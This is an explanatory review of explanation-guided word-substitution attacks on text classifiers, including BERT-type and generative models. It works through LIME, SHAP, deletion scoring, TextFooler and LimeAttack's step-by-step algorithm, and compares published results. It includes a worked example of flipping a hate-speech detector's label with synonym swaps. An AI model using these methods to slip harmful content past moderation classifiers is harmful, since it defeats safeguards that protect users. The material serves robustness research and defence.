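# Explanation-guided attacks on text classifiers, their transfer to other language models, and defences against them

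## What is an explanation-guided attack on a text classifier?

An explanation-guided attack makes a text classifier give a wrong answer by changing the words on which its answer depends most. The attacker finds these words using a technique for explaining the answers of machine-learning models, then alters them, usually by swapping in synonyms, until the classifier's answer changes. Text classifiers filter spam, flag hate speech, sort news and measure public opinion. Someone might use the attack to get an abusive post past moderation, while a developer might use it to find a classifier's weak spots before anyone else does.

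### Classifiers and attributions

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Film reviews may have two classes, positive and negative, while news stories may be sorted into four or more topics. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and predict the label with the highest one. For example, a classifier might give a review a probability of 0.92 for positive and 0.08 for negative. If an attacker replaces one word, the probabilities might change to 0.55 and 0.45. The predicted label is still positive, but it is now much closer to changing. An attacker can see this progress only if the classifier reveals its probabilities as well as its labels.

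Papers on word-level attacks mostly test four families of model. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects local word patterns by sliding filters a few words wide over the text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words in order and carries a memory forward, so early words can affect how it handles later ones. A BERT-type encoder (BERT itself, DistilBERT, RoBERTa) relates every word in the text to every other, and is pretrained on a large body of text before being fine-tuned on labelled examples. A generative language model produces text piece by piece, and works as a classifier when prompted or fine-tuned to output a label. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as its generative models. The Qwen2.5 model is small by 2026 standards, and papers in this field may include models of that size when they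 report results on "large language models".

An attribution scores each word of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. For one positive film review in *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), the attribution method LIME gave the word "clever" an importance of 36%. To score the words, LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked copies of the text. SHAP, the other common method, estimates each word's average contribution over all subsets of the other words. With either method, a high score for "clever" means that this classifier relies on the word, whether or not a human reader would.

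Why should an explanation help an attacker at all? Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give a neat argument for attributions that come from a model's gradients. Write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ on input $x$. Close to a given input $x_0$, a linear function approximates it:

$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c^T (x - x_0)$$

The gradient $w_c$ of $f_c$ is a list of slopes, one per input feature. When $w_c$ is used as an explanation, its large entries mark the features that matter most to the prediction. The same list gives the direction in which a small step increases $f_c$ fastest, so an attacker can use it to lower $f_c$ by moving the input along $-w_c$.

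The argument is weaker for text. An attacker can't change "clever" slightly and has to replace it with another word, which may lie well outside the region where the linear approximation holds. An attribution therefore suggests which word to replace, but not what to replace it with.

### When an altered text counts as adversarial

Changing a classifier's answer is easy if anything goes. Turn "a wonderful film" into "a dreadful film" and the label flips, as it should. An adversarial text is one where the prediction changes although the meaning and the correct label have not. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced the widely used word-substitution attack TextFooler, put the requirement as

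$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X), \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $X$ the original text, $X_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one, and $\text{Sim}$ a similarity score that must not fall below a threshold $\epsilon$. In words, they ask for more: people should still give the text the same label, judge that it means the same, and find it natural and grammatical. The formula is only a mechanical stand-in for those three conditions. TextFooler computes $\text{Sim}$ with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers for comparison, and a text can pass that check while a human reader would object.

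Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2023) attacked hate-speech detectors in *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*, and one of their examples arguably meets the definition. The original post told women not to complain about housework and men to always take out the trash. The attack changed "always" to "permanently" and "trash" to "rubbish", and the detector's label changed from offensive, with 92% probability, to inoffensive, with 51%. The new wording is clumsy, but it keeps the stereotype, so the correct label is still offensive.

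In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, Chiramal and Soh (2025) ran PWWS, an older synonym-swapping attack, on a review that praised a director's "tremendous skill". The attack changed this to "terrible skill". The classifier's prediction changed, so the software recorded a success, but a human reader would say that the new prediction was right.

Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) note in *XAI-Attack* that the literature has no single formal definition of an adversarial example. They choose a permissive one, which requires the altered text to keep the meaning relevant to its label but doesn't limit how noticeable the change can be. Their method inserts a word into the text, at the front in the main experiments. Many of the resulting texts would fail Jin and colleagues' fluency condition, so success figures from the two papers would not measure the same thing.

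Attackers can change a text at several levels. A character-level change alters spelling ("idiot" becomes "idi0t") and can disrupt how a model splits text into units. A word-level change replaces, inserts or removes whole words. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) lists the usual sources of replacement words: word embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together in a numerical space; the lexical database WordNet; and masked language models, which propose words to fill a gap.

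A paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) paraphrase Bangla sentences either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into English and back.

Attributions suit word-level changes because they give each word its own score. After a paraphrase, the word with the top score may be gone. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) argues that this focus on single words is a limitation, because word swaps are not enough against a system that retrieves documents and then draws a conclusion from them. The objection is weaker against a lone classifier, which is the setting of nearly all the explanation-guided work.

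### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds the important words depends on what the target model (the model the attacker wants to fool) gives away.

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. This is the worst case for a defender, but it is unusual for a commercial service. With score-based access, sometimes called soft-label access, the attacker submits texts and receives the class probabilities. The attacker can then delete one word at a time and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls, which is called the deletion score. With hard-label access, the attacker receives only the predicted label.

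Deletion barely works in the hard-label case. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *LimeAttack* that removing a single word rarely changes the label, so nearly every word looks equally unimportant. They instead mask words at random, collect the labels for many such copies, and use LIME to rank the words from these results. They also argue that hard-label access with few permitted queries is the realistic case, since services' interfaces limit the number of calls.

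Papers use the terms "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Ahmed and colleagues call one of their attacks gray-box because it ranks words by leaving each one out and observing the model's confidence. Jin and colleagues do essentially the same thing and call it black-box. It is safer to ask what information the attacker receives than to rely on the label.

The operator may also publish an explanation with each prediction, for instance by highlighting the words that led to a post's removal. Chiramal and Soh warn that such explanations reveal a system's weaknesses to all its users. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because they computed the explanations themselves, using LIME on models that anyone can download.

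An attacker often doesn't need a published explanation, because anyone who can query a classifier enough times can produce one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) stresses that neither method assumes any knowledge of a model's inner workings, and Bayer and colleagues run both on labels alone. Publishing an explanation would mainly save the attacker the queries needed to produce it.

### Other uses of explanations, and a blurred boundary

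Explanations also turn up in two neighbouring lines of research, and the titles make them easy to confuse with this one. In the first, someone alters a text so that its explanation changes while the prediction stays put. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, describe an algorithm of this sort. The person it deceives is whoever relies on the explanation, say a moderator checking why the system flagged a post. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) does something similar to LIME with a program called XAIFooler, which sets aside the words that LIME ranks highest and alters others. An explanation-guided attack does the reverse and goes straight for the top of the list. (*Fooling LIME and SHAP* is different again: it leaves the texts alone and builds a classifier designed to mislead both methods.)

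The XAIFooler paper also reports that LIME is unstable even when nobody has tampered with the text, and this instability affects attacks guided by LIME.

A second related line of research uses explanations for defence. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, use SHAP scores to detect texts that an attacker has altered.

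Explanation-guided attacks are harder to separate from word-substitution attacks in general. TextFooler ranks words by deletion score, which is arguably a crude attribution. LIME also leaves words out but, as Bayer and colleagues describe it, then weights the altered copies by their similarity to the original and fits a local model to them. Ahmed and colleagues even say that interpretability tools underpin many of the standard attacks.

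It is still useful to reserve the term "explanation-guided" for attacks that run a full attribution method, and to count TextFooler and similar attacks as ordinary word substitution. Much of the evidence on word-level attacks comes from ordinary word substitution. Applying it to explanation-guided attacks requires inference, because both kinds of attack replace words in much the same way but may choose different words to replace.

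### How researchers score an attack

Papers on these attacks often report four numbers. After-attack accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose prediction the attack changes. The share of words changed roughly measures the damage to the text, and the number of queries measures the effort the attack takes.

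Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that average 215 words. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, which means it succeeded on 85% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly. It changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a typical review, and used 1,134 queries per review. Ranking the words by deletion takes one query per word, so roughly 215 of those queries were used to find the words to change and the rest to try out synonyms.

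Papers define the success rate differently. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, count only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, as do Ahmed and colleagues. The formula that Zhu and colleagues print divides the number of wrong answers after the attack, including those that were already wrong, by the number of texts in the dataset. The difference is small in the BERT example, where this formula gives 86.4% instead of 85%, but it can be much larger when the classifier is less accurate. If a classifier is right only 60% of the time and the attack has no effect, the second formula, taken literally, gives a success rate of 40%.

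Kumbam and colleagues use another measure, accuracy under attack divided by accuracy before the attack. For the BERT example it is 0.15, which is one minus the 85% success rate.

The share of words changed and the query count also need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues average the share of words changed over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on difficult texts can appear to change few words. Query counts depend heavily on the rules of the test. Liang and colleagues allow 100 queries per text, less than half the number TextFooler would need just to rank the words in an average IMDB review. None of the four numbers establishes that the altered text kept its meaning. This is presumably part of why Bayer and colleagues don't report a success rate, which they argue does not indicate a method's quality on its own.

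### Whether the attack carries over, and what stops it

A high success rate on one classifier leaves two practical questions open. The first is whether the attack also works on other models. An attacker who cannot query the target model freely can build or download a surrogate model, develop the attack on that, and send only the finished text to the target. Liu and colleagues regard this as the main reason why keeping a model secret offers limited protection. Whether it works depends on the transfer rate, the share of texts altered to fool one model that also fool another. Explanation-guided attacks in particular may transfer poorly, because an attribution describes which words one model relies on, and another model may rely on different ones. Research on transfer is at an early stage even for word substitution in general. *SEP-Attack* (2026) finds only a few transfer-based methods for text,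 all of which use several surrogate models at once, compared with a much larger body of work on images.

A developer can try to stop the attack by training the classifier on altered texts with their correct labels (adversarial training), or by detecting and repairing suspicious words before the text reaches the classifier (input sanitisation). A stricter approach is to try to prove that no substitution from a stated list can change the prediction on a given text (certified robustness). How well the first two defences work depends on which attacker the developer assumes. A defence that holds against TextFooler as published may fail against someone who knows about it and designs the attack around it.

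## How does an attacker get from word scores to a changed prediction?

A 20-word review with 50 possible synonyms for each word allows 1,000 single-word changes and 475,000 two-word changes. An attacker can't try them all, so most word-level attacks run in two stages. The attacker first ranks the words by how strongly the prediction depends on them, then works down the ranking and tries replacements until the label changes. *Additive Feature Attribution Explainable Methods to Craft Adversarial Attacks for Text Classification* (Chai, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls these stages sensitivity estimation and perturbation execution. LIME and SHAP are used only in the ranking stage, and the replacement stage can be much the same without them. For example, LimeAttack ranks words with LIME and TextFooler doesn't, but both take their synonyms from the same kind of word vectors.

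### Scoring a word by deleting it

The simplest way to test a word is to take it out. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasing words, among other things, as a way to interpret neural networks, and the same idea serves an attacker. For a text $X$ that the model labels $Y$, the deletion score of word $w_i$ is

$$I(w_i) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

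where $F_Y$ is the model's probability for $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word. Jin and colleagues add a second term when the deletion by itself flips the label, namely the rise in the new label's probability, which pushes such words up the ranking. A text of $n$ words costs $n$ queries, plus one for the unaltered text.

Deletion tests each word while all the others are still in place. This goes wrong when two words do the same job. Take the review "dull, boring film" and suppose a classifier gives these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

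| Text | P(negative) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| dull, boring film | 0.95 | negative |
| dull film | 0.94 | negative |
| boring film | 0.94 | negative |
| film | 0.40 | positive |

The deletion score is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 for each adjective, so neither seems to matter, yet removing both flips the label. In a three-word text the poor ranking does no harm, since there is hardly anything else to change. In a longer review, any word with a deletion score of 0.02 would rank above both adjectives, and the attacker would use queries on it first. Chai and colleagues call this problem "overlapping token sensitivities" and built an attack, XATA, that ranks words with LIME or SHAP instead of deletion scores.

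### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to divide a prediction among input features. If $N$ is the set of $n$ words and $f(S)$ is the model's output when it knows only the words in $S$, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

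The formula describes adding words to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and measuring how much the probability changes when word $i$ is added. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders, and the fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the words of $S$ come before $i$.

In the example, "film" stays in place, so only two orders matter. If "dull" is added before "boring", the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.94, a gain of 0.54. If it is added second, the gain is 0.01. The average of these gains, 0.275, is the score for "dull", and "boring" gets the same score by symmetry. The two scores add up to 0.55, the full rise from 0.40 to 0.95, whereas the deletion scores account for only 0.02 of it.

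Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They show that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties. The first is that an absent feature gets a score of zero. The second, consistency, requires that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other words are. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee that replacing the top-scoring word will change the label. An attacker learns from the values in the example that both adjectives matter, but not that changing one is nearly useless unless the other changes too.

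The exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of the text's words. If the attacker removes the words outside each subset, a text of $n$ words takes $2^n$ queries, which is over a million for a 20-word review.

### LIME's linear fit

LIME estimates all the scores at once from a random sample of such subsets. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, write the linear model that LIME fits to the masked copies as

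$$g(z) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the copy still has word $i$ and 0 if not. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the word's score. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original text $x$, so the weight $\pi$ makes copies with few missing words count most, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the linear model simple. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of words with a non-zero score. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that the default software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients. It also reports that LIME for text removes every occurrence of a word together. A word that appears three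 times therefore gets one score, although the attacker might need to replace only one of the three.

LIME's scores for "dull, boring film" depend on how it weights the four versions of the text. Suppose it fits all four with a negligible penalty. With equal weights, each adjective scores 0.275, the same as its Shapley value. If the full text has a weight of 1, each one-adjective version 0.5 and the bare "film" 0.1 (these weights are invented too), each adjective's score drops to about 0.12. As the weight on "film" shrinks towards zero, the score approaches 0.01, which is the deletion score. Fitting LIME only to close copies therefore underrates words like these, much as deletion does.

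Lundberg and Lee turn this sensitivity into a method. Their Kernel SHAP uses LIME's linear fit without a penalty, and replaces the weight with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

for a copy that keeps $s$ of the $n$ words. With these weights the fit recovers the Shapley values. In a 20-word review, a copy with one word missing gets a weight of 0.05, and so does a copy with one word left, while a copy with ten words left gets about a millionth. Nearly empty copies are where overlapping words show up, and LIME's usual weights play those copies down. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), compared the two weightings directly and found that the choice significantly changes how much credit each feature gets for non-linear effects.

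LIME does better when words don't interact. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that for a linear classifier, a word's LIME score is its coefficient in the classifier times its value in the input, up to a constant factor and small errors. A constant factor doesn't affect the ranking, so an attacker would get nearly the right order, but the classifiers worth attacking are rarely linear.

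These methods need very different numbers of queries. The table compares the numbers for an average-length IMDB film review and a 20-word one. The figures are based on LIME's default of 5,000 copies, given in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, and SHAP's default of 2,048 samples plus two per feature, given in the software's documentation.

| Ranking method | 20 words | 215 words |
|---|---|---|
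| Deletion | 20 | 215 |
| SHAP, default sampling | 2,088 | 2,478 |
| LIME, default sampling | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about 5 × 10⁶⁴ |

Zhu and colleagues mention that the free service of HuggingFace, a company that hosts models, typically allows 200 calls a minute. At that rate, ranking the words of a single review with LIME's default number of copies would take 25 minutes. An attacker can use fewer copies, but that makes LIME even less stable, because the scores then depend more on which copies it randomly generates.

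### Finding a replacement

Once the words are in order, the attacker needs substitutes that preserve the meaning. For each word, TextFooler takes the 50 nearest words in a space of word vectors and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because they come from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. An attack that replaced "expensive" with either word would flip the label of many reviews, but the new label would be right because the meaning would have changed too.

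Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors using lists of known antonyms $A$ and synonyms $S$. With $d$ for the old distance between two words (one minus their cosine similarity) and $d'$ for the new one, it minimises

$$\sum_{(u,w) \in A} \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - d'(u,w)\bigr) + \sum_{(u,w) \in S} d'(u,w) + \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\bigl(0,\, d'(i,j) - d(i,j)\bigr)$$

The first sum pushes the vectors of antonyms apart until they are at least at right angles, and the second pulls those of synonyms together. The third keeps words that were close neighbours near each other, to preserve the information already in the vectors. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs.

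After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". These are much better, but "afford" is a verb, and "British" still had "BBC" as a neighbour. Counter-fitting raised the best vectors' correlation with human ratings from 0.69 to 0.74 on a standard test of word similarity, compared with 0.78 for an average human annotator. Among the worst remaining errors were similarity scores that were far too high for "bride" and "groom" and for "breakfast" and "dinner". A synonym list from counter-fitted vectors therefore contains some words that aren't synonyms, so the attack needs further checks.

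Other sources of candidates fail in other ways. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, so an attack can pick a synonym of the wrong sense. A masked language model proposes words that fit the context, but words with opposite meanings can fit the same context, as "brilliant" and "dull" both fit "a ___ film". Attacks that use these models therefore depend heavily on the similarity check that follows.

TextFooler requires a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, which would remove "afford". The whole altered text must also pass the similarity check, for which TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder. Jin and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about what the altered text has to resemble. Its prose compares each candidate text with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the current version, which may already contain several swaps. If the pseudocode is followed,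 each swap can pass the check even as the text becomes very different from the original.

TextFooler then queries the target model with the surviving candidates. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the original label's probability most, if any lowers it, and moves to the next word. This greedy rule partly makes up for a bad word ranking. In "dull, boring film", TextFooler might first accept a swap for "dull" that lowers the probability by only 0.01, then find a swap for "boring" that lowers it much more. Attacking BERT on MR, a collection of film reviews about 20 words long, took an average of 166 queries per review.

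Similarity scores for these attacks are hard to compare across papers. Jin and colleagues report an average of 0.65 for TextFooler against BERT on MR. Zhu and colleagues report 94.4% for the same attack on the same kind of model and dataset, and both groups used the Universal Sentence Encoder. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words, whereas Jin and colleagues' attack changed 16.7%, which presumably explains part of the gap.

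### Ranking with labels only

TextFooler needs probabilities at both stages. If the attacker sees only labels, both deletion scores in the example are zero. Even a word whose removal cuts the probability from 0.95 to 0.60 scores zero, because the label stays the same.

Copies with several words missing get around this. Write 1 for negative and 0 for positive, and the four versions of the example give 1, 1, 1 and 0. An equally weighted linear fit then gives each adjective a score of 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues had already allowed LIME to work from a yes-or-no output instead of a probability, and LimeAttack, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, builds a full attack on this:

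1. It makes as many masked copies as the text has words, replacing random words in each copy with a mask marker.
2. It queries the target model with the copies and records the labels.
3. It fits LIME's weighted linear model to the labels, drops stop words such as "the", and ranks the remaining words by their coefficients.
4. It takes the 50 nearest neighbours of each word in counter-fitted vectors as candidates.
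5. It substitutes the candidates for the top-ranked word and queries the model with the results. If any text flips the label, it returns the one most similar to the original.
6. Otherwise it keeps a small set of the altered texts and repeats the substitution on each of them with the next word in the ranking.

Steps 5 and 6 make up a beam search, which carries several partial solutions forward where TextFooler carries one. TextFooler keeps the text with the lowest probability for the original label. LimeAttack gets only the predicted label, which is the same for every text that has failed so far, so it uses the sentence encoder's similarity score instead. A text that is less similar to the original may be closer to changing the prediction, but it is also less likely to keep the meaning. Zhu and colleagues therefore fill one third of the set with the most similar texts, one third with the least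 similar, and one third with a random draw from the rest. They set the size of the set to ten, which their rounding rule reduces to nine.

Against BERT on MR, with up to 1,000 queries per text, the mixture succeeded on 39.3% of reviews, more than any of its components alone. Keeping only the most similar texts gave 35.8%, keeping a random set 32.1%, and keeping only the least similar 31.5%. Low similarity alone is therefore a poor guide to which text's prediction is about to change.

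The ranking in step 3 is based on very little information. An 18-word review, the average length that Zhu and colleagues give for MR, yields 18 yes-or-no answers, and the linear model has to estimate 19 numbers from them, so the solution is unique only because of the penalty term. If every masked copy keeps the original label, the answers contain no information about the words. The ranking still did better than a random word order in Zhu and colleagues' test.

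Their description of the weights is also puzzling. They set $\sigma$ to 25 and use cosine similarity, which here lies between 0 and 1, as the distance. Taken literally, that gives every copy a weight between 0.998 and 1, and slightly favours the copies furthest from the original. The software probably measures cosine distance on a scale of 0 to 100, in which case 25 would correspond to LIME's default width of 0.25.

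In one example, a 19-word sentence calls a film-maker "commercial yet inventive". LimeAttack changed a CNN's prediction after 43 queries by replacing "inventive" with "contrivance". TextFooler's part-of-speech check should have rejected that swap, since "contrivance" is a noun. LeapAttack, a rival attack that uses no explanation, found the same swap in 30 queries.

### How LimeAttack compared with its rivals

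Earlier hard-label attacks work in the opposite direction. They replace words at random until the label flips, which usually damages the text badly, and then try to bring the text back towards the original while keeping the changed label. HLBB does this with a genetic algorithm, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack search the space of word vectors, and TextHacker learns a table of word importance as the attack proceeds. These steps take queries, so a tight query limit should favour an attack that starts from the original text.

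Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 texts per dataset, with 100 queries per text and less than 10% of the words changed, and averaged five runs. For BERT, the success rates on MR and on SST-2, another set of sentences from film reviews, were:

| Attack | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 27.0% | 24.9% |
| LeapAttack | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| TextHacker | 26.5% | 25.4% |
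| LimeAttack | 29.2% | 27.8% |

LimeAttack narrowly came first on both datasets, beating the best rival by 2.2 points on MR, or 22 reviews in 1,000, and by 1.7 points on SST-2. Zhu and colleagues' significance test gives p = 0.067 for the comparison with TextHoaxer on MR, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The lead over LeapAttack on SST-2 is clearly significant, but this means only that it would probably remain if the experiment were rerun with different random seeds. LimeAttack's texts were somewhat less similar to the originals than those of TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, because those two methods optimise similarity directly.

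The absolute rates are also uncertain. BERT got 14% of the MR reviews wrong before any attack. If Zhu and colleagues applied their success formula as printed, those reviews account for about 14 of the 29.2 points. This would inflate all five rates alike without changing their order.

With a far larger budget of 1,000 or 2,000 queries (the paper gives both figures for what seems to be the same experiment), LimeAttack still led for BERT on SST-2, with 42.5% against 38.0%. It fell slightly behind its best rival for BERT on Yahoo questions and for an LSTM on news stories. These results also predate *LBA* (2026), a hard-label attack for small query budgets, which reports smaller changes and higher similarity on MR and Yelp reviews than the other attacks in its comparison, at every budget tested.

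The rules of the main test also limit what any ranking could achieve. In an 18-word review, one changed word is 5.6% of the text and two are 11.1%, so a review of average length allows only one change. The query limit is nearly as tight. Ranking the words takes 18 queries and testing replacements for the first word takes up to 50 more, which can leave only 32 for everything else. Under these rules, if the classifier behaves like the one in the worked example, an attacker cannot change its prediction for a review that calls a film both dull and boring. A perfect Shapley ranking would put both adjectives at the top, but the attacker could change only one.

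## Does an explanation give the attacker anything that simpler queries do not?

When a classifier returns probabilities, nobody has convincingly shown that LIME or SHAP picks better words to attack than plain deletion, although they may help on long texts. When it returns only labels, deletion stops working, and an attribution method does clearly better than choosing words at random. Researchers disagree mainly about the first case.

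### With probabilities visible

Chai and colleagues make the strongest claim for explanations. They tested XATA on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews, and report that it beat attacks that rank words by gradients or by deletion. They object to deletion because of words with overlapping meanings, as in "dull, boring film". They object to gradients because these miss "token directionality", which presumably means that the size of a gradient doesn't show whether a word supports the predicted label or counts against it. The abstract of their 2021 preprint, on ScienceGate's *sensitivity estimation* page, lists the target models as an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a CNN and BERT. Neither abstract gives figures for the wins, so they don't show how large the margin was or whether XATA used more queries than its rivals.

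Zhu and colleagues tried the same idea and found no significant advantage. They took a score-based attack, replaced its deletion scores with LIME scores, and ran both versions on MR, the collection of short film reviews:

| Target model | "Success rate", deletion | "Success rate", LIME | Words changed, deletion | Words changed, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| LSTM | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12.3% | 12.8% |
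| BERT | 8.2 | 8.1 | 16.3% | 17.4% |

The first two columns are almost certainly mislabelled. An attack that succeeds on 1% of reviews would be useless, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat either version that way, so the figures are probably the models' accuracy after the attack. If so, both versions fooled the models on nearly every review, and a better ranking could hardly raise the success rate. The share of words changed is more informative, and deletion changed a slightly smaller share for all three models.

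This doesn't refute Chai and colleagues, because the texts were so different in length. An MR review has about 18 words and an IMDB review about 215. A long review has more room to repeat its verdict in different words, and that repetition makes the results of deletion misleading.

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT*, offer some evidence that length matters. They compared a LIME-guided attack with BERT-Attack, which ranks words by masking them one at a time. Both use a BERT model to propose replacements. The target was a BERT classifier, with 1,000 texts per dataset, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

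| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy after BERT-Attack | Accuracy after LIME attack | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, LIME attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 10.6% | 16.2% | 213 | 387 |
| Yelp | 157 | 5.1% | 6.1% | 273 | 352 |
| IMDB | 215 | 11.4% | 4.1% | 454 | 742 |
| Fake news | 885 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 1,558 | 2,981 |

The LIME attack did better than the masking attack on the two datasets with long texts and worse on the two with shorter texts. Gao and colleagues point out this pattern, but they also say that switching from masking to LIME improves the attack "noticeably", which is true on average but on only two of the four datasets. Four datasets is a small sample, and they differ in more than length. On fake news, the LIME attack also changed 4.0% of the words, compared with 1.1% for the masking attack, so some of its lead there may come from changing more words.

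The comparison has two further problems. The figures for TextFooler on IMDB in the same table are identical to those in TextFooler's original paper, so Gao and colleagues probably copied BERT-Attack's figures from its paper too, instead of running both attacks under the same conditions. The query counts are also surprisingly low. LIME uses 5,000 masked copies of each text by default, but the whole attack on an AG News story reportedly took 387 queries. Gao and colleagues may have used far fewer copies or left LIME's queries out of the count. If they used the default and didn't count those queries, the true number per AG News story would be about fourteen times the printed one.

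Even if LIME does better on long texts, that might be only because it uses more queries. An attacker could use extra queries for deletion too, for instance by removing words in pairs, which would expose overlaps like the one in "dull, boring film". An 18-word review has 153 pairs, which is feasible if the model allows a few hundred queries. A 215-word review has 23,005, and a random sample of masked copies can catch overlapping words with far fewer queries. This would also explain why LIME helps only on the longer texts, but a fair test would need to give both methods the same number of queries.

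LIME's instability is another drawback. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* reports that a deliberate attack on LIME's explanations changed them by 101% or 128% more than LIME's inherent instability did, depending on the measure, so the instability alone had roughly half the effect of the attack. Deletion scores are the same every time, provided the model gives the same answer to the same text.

It is also unclear which attribution method an attacker should prefer. Chai and colleagues report in a preprint that SHAP leads to more effective attacks than older methods. But *NaturalAdversaries* (2022), which uses LIME scores to attack classifiers without access to their weights, reports that SHAP's results were "less promising" in early experiments. Zhu and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME when the attacker could see only the classifier's labels, and found practically no difference at 100 queries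 per text. With 2,000 queries, SHAP was 1.8 points ahead on both model-dataset pairs they tested.

### With labels only

Zhu and colleagues argue that explanations are most useful when the attacker can't see probabilities. To measure what the LIME ranking contributes to LimeAttack, they replaced it with a random word order and attacked BERT with a budget of 1,000 queries per text:

| Dataset | Success, random order | Success, LIME order | Queries, random order | Queries, LIME order |
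|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 30.1% | 39.3% | 157 | 153 |
| SST-2 | 32.1% | 36.5% | 148 | 133 |

Ranking words with LIME instead of choosing them in random order raised the success rate by 9.2 points on MR and 4.4 points on SST-2. (The paper's text reports the second gain as 6%, which doesn't match its table.) It also reduced the share of words changed by half a point on each dataset. The random order still achieved about three-quarters of LIME's success rate on MR and seven-eighths on SST-2, so much of the success comes from the synonym search, regardless of which word it starts with. LIME's ranking looks more valuable if the success rates include reviews that BERT already misclassified, as the printed formula implies. Subtracting those 14 points on MR leaves roughly 16% for the random order and 25% for LIME.

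This experiment compares LIME with chance, so it can't show that LIME is better than another way of ranking words from labels. Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing that when they replaced LIME with SHAP or with a decision tree, a model that sorts the masked copies through a series of yes-or-no questions. Against the CNN on MR, with 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 49.9% of reviews with LIME, 49.7% with SHAP and 50.1% with the decision tree. The useful information seems to come from the masked copies, and how they are turned into scores hardly matters when there are so few. A much cruder method might work as well, such as counting how often the label flips when a given word is missing.

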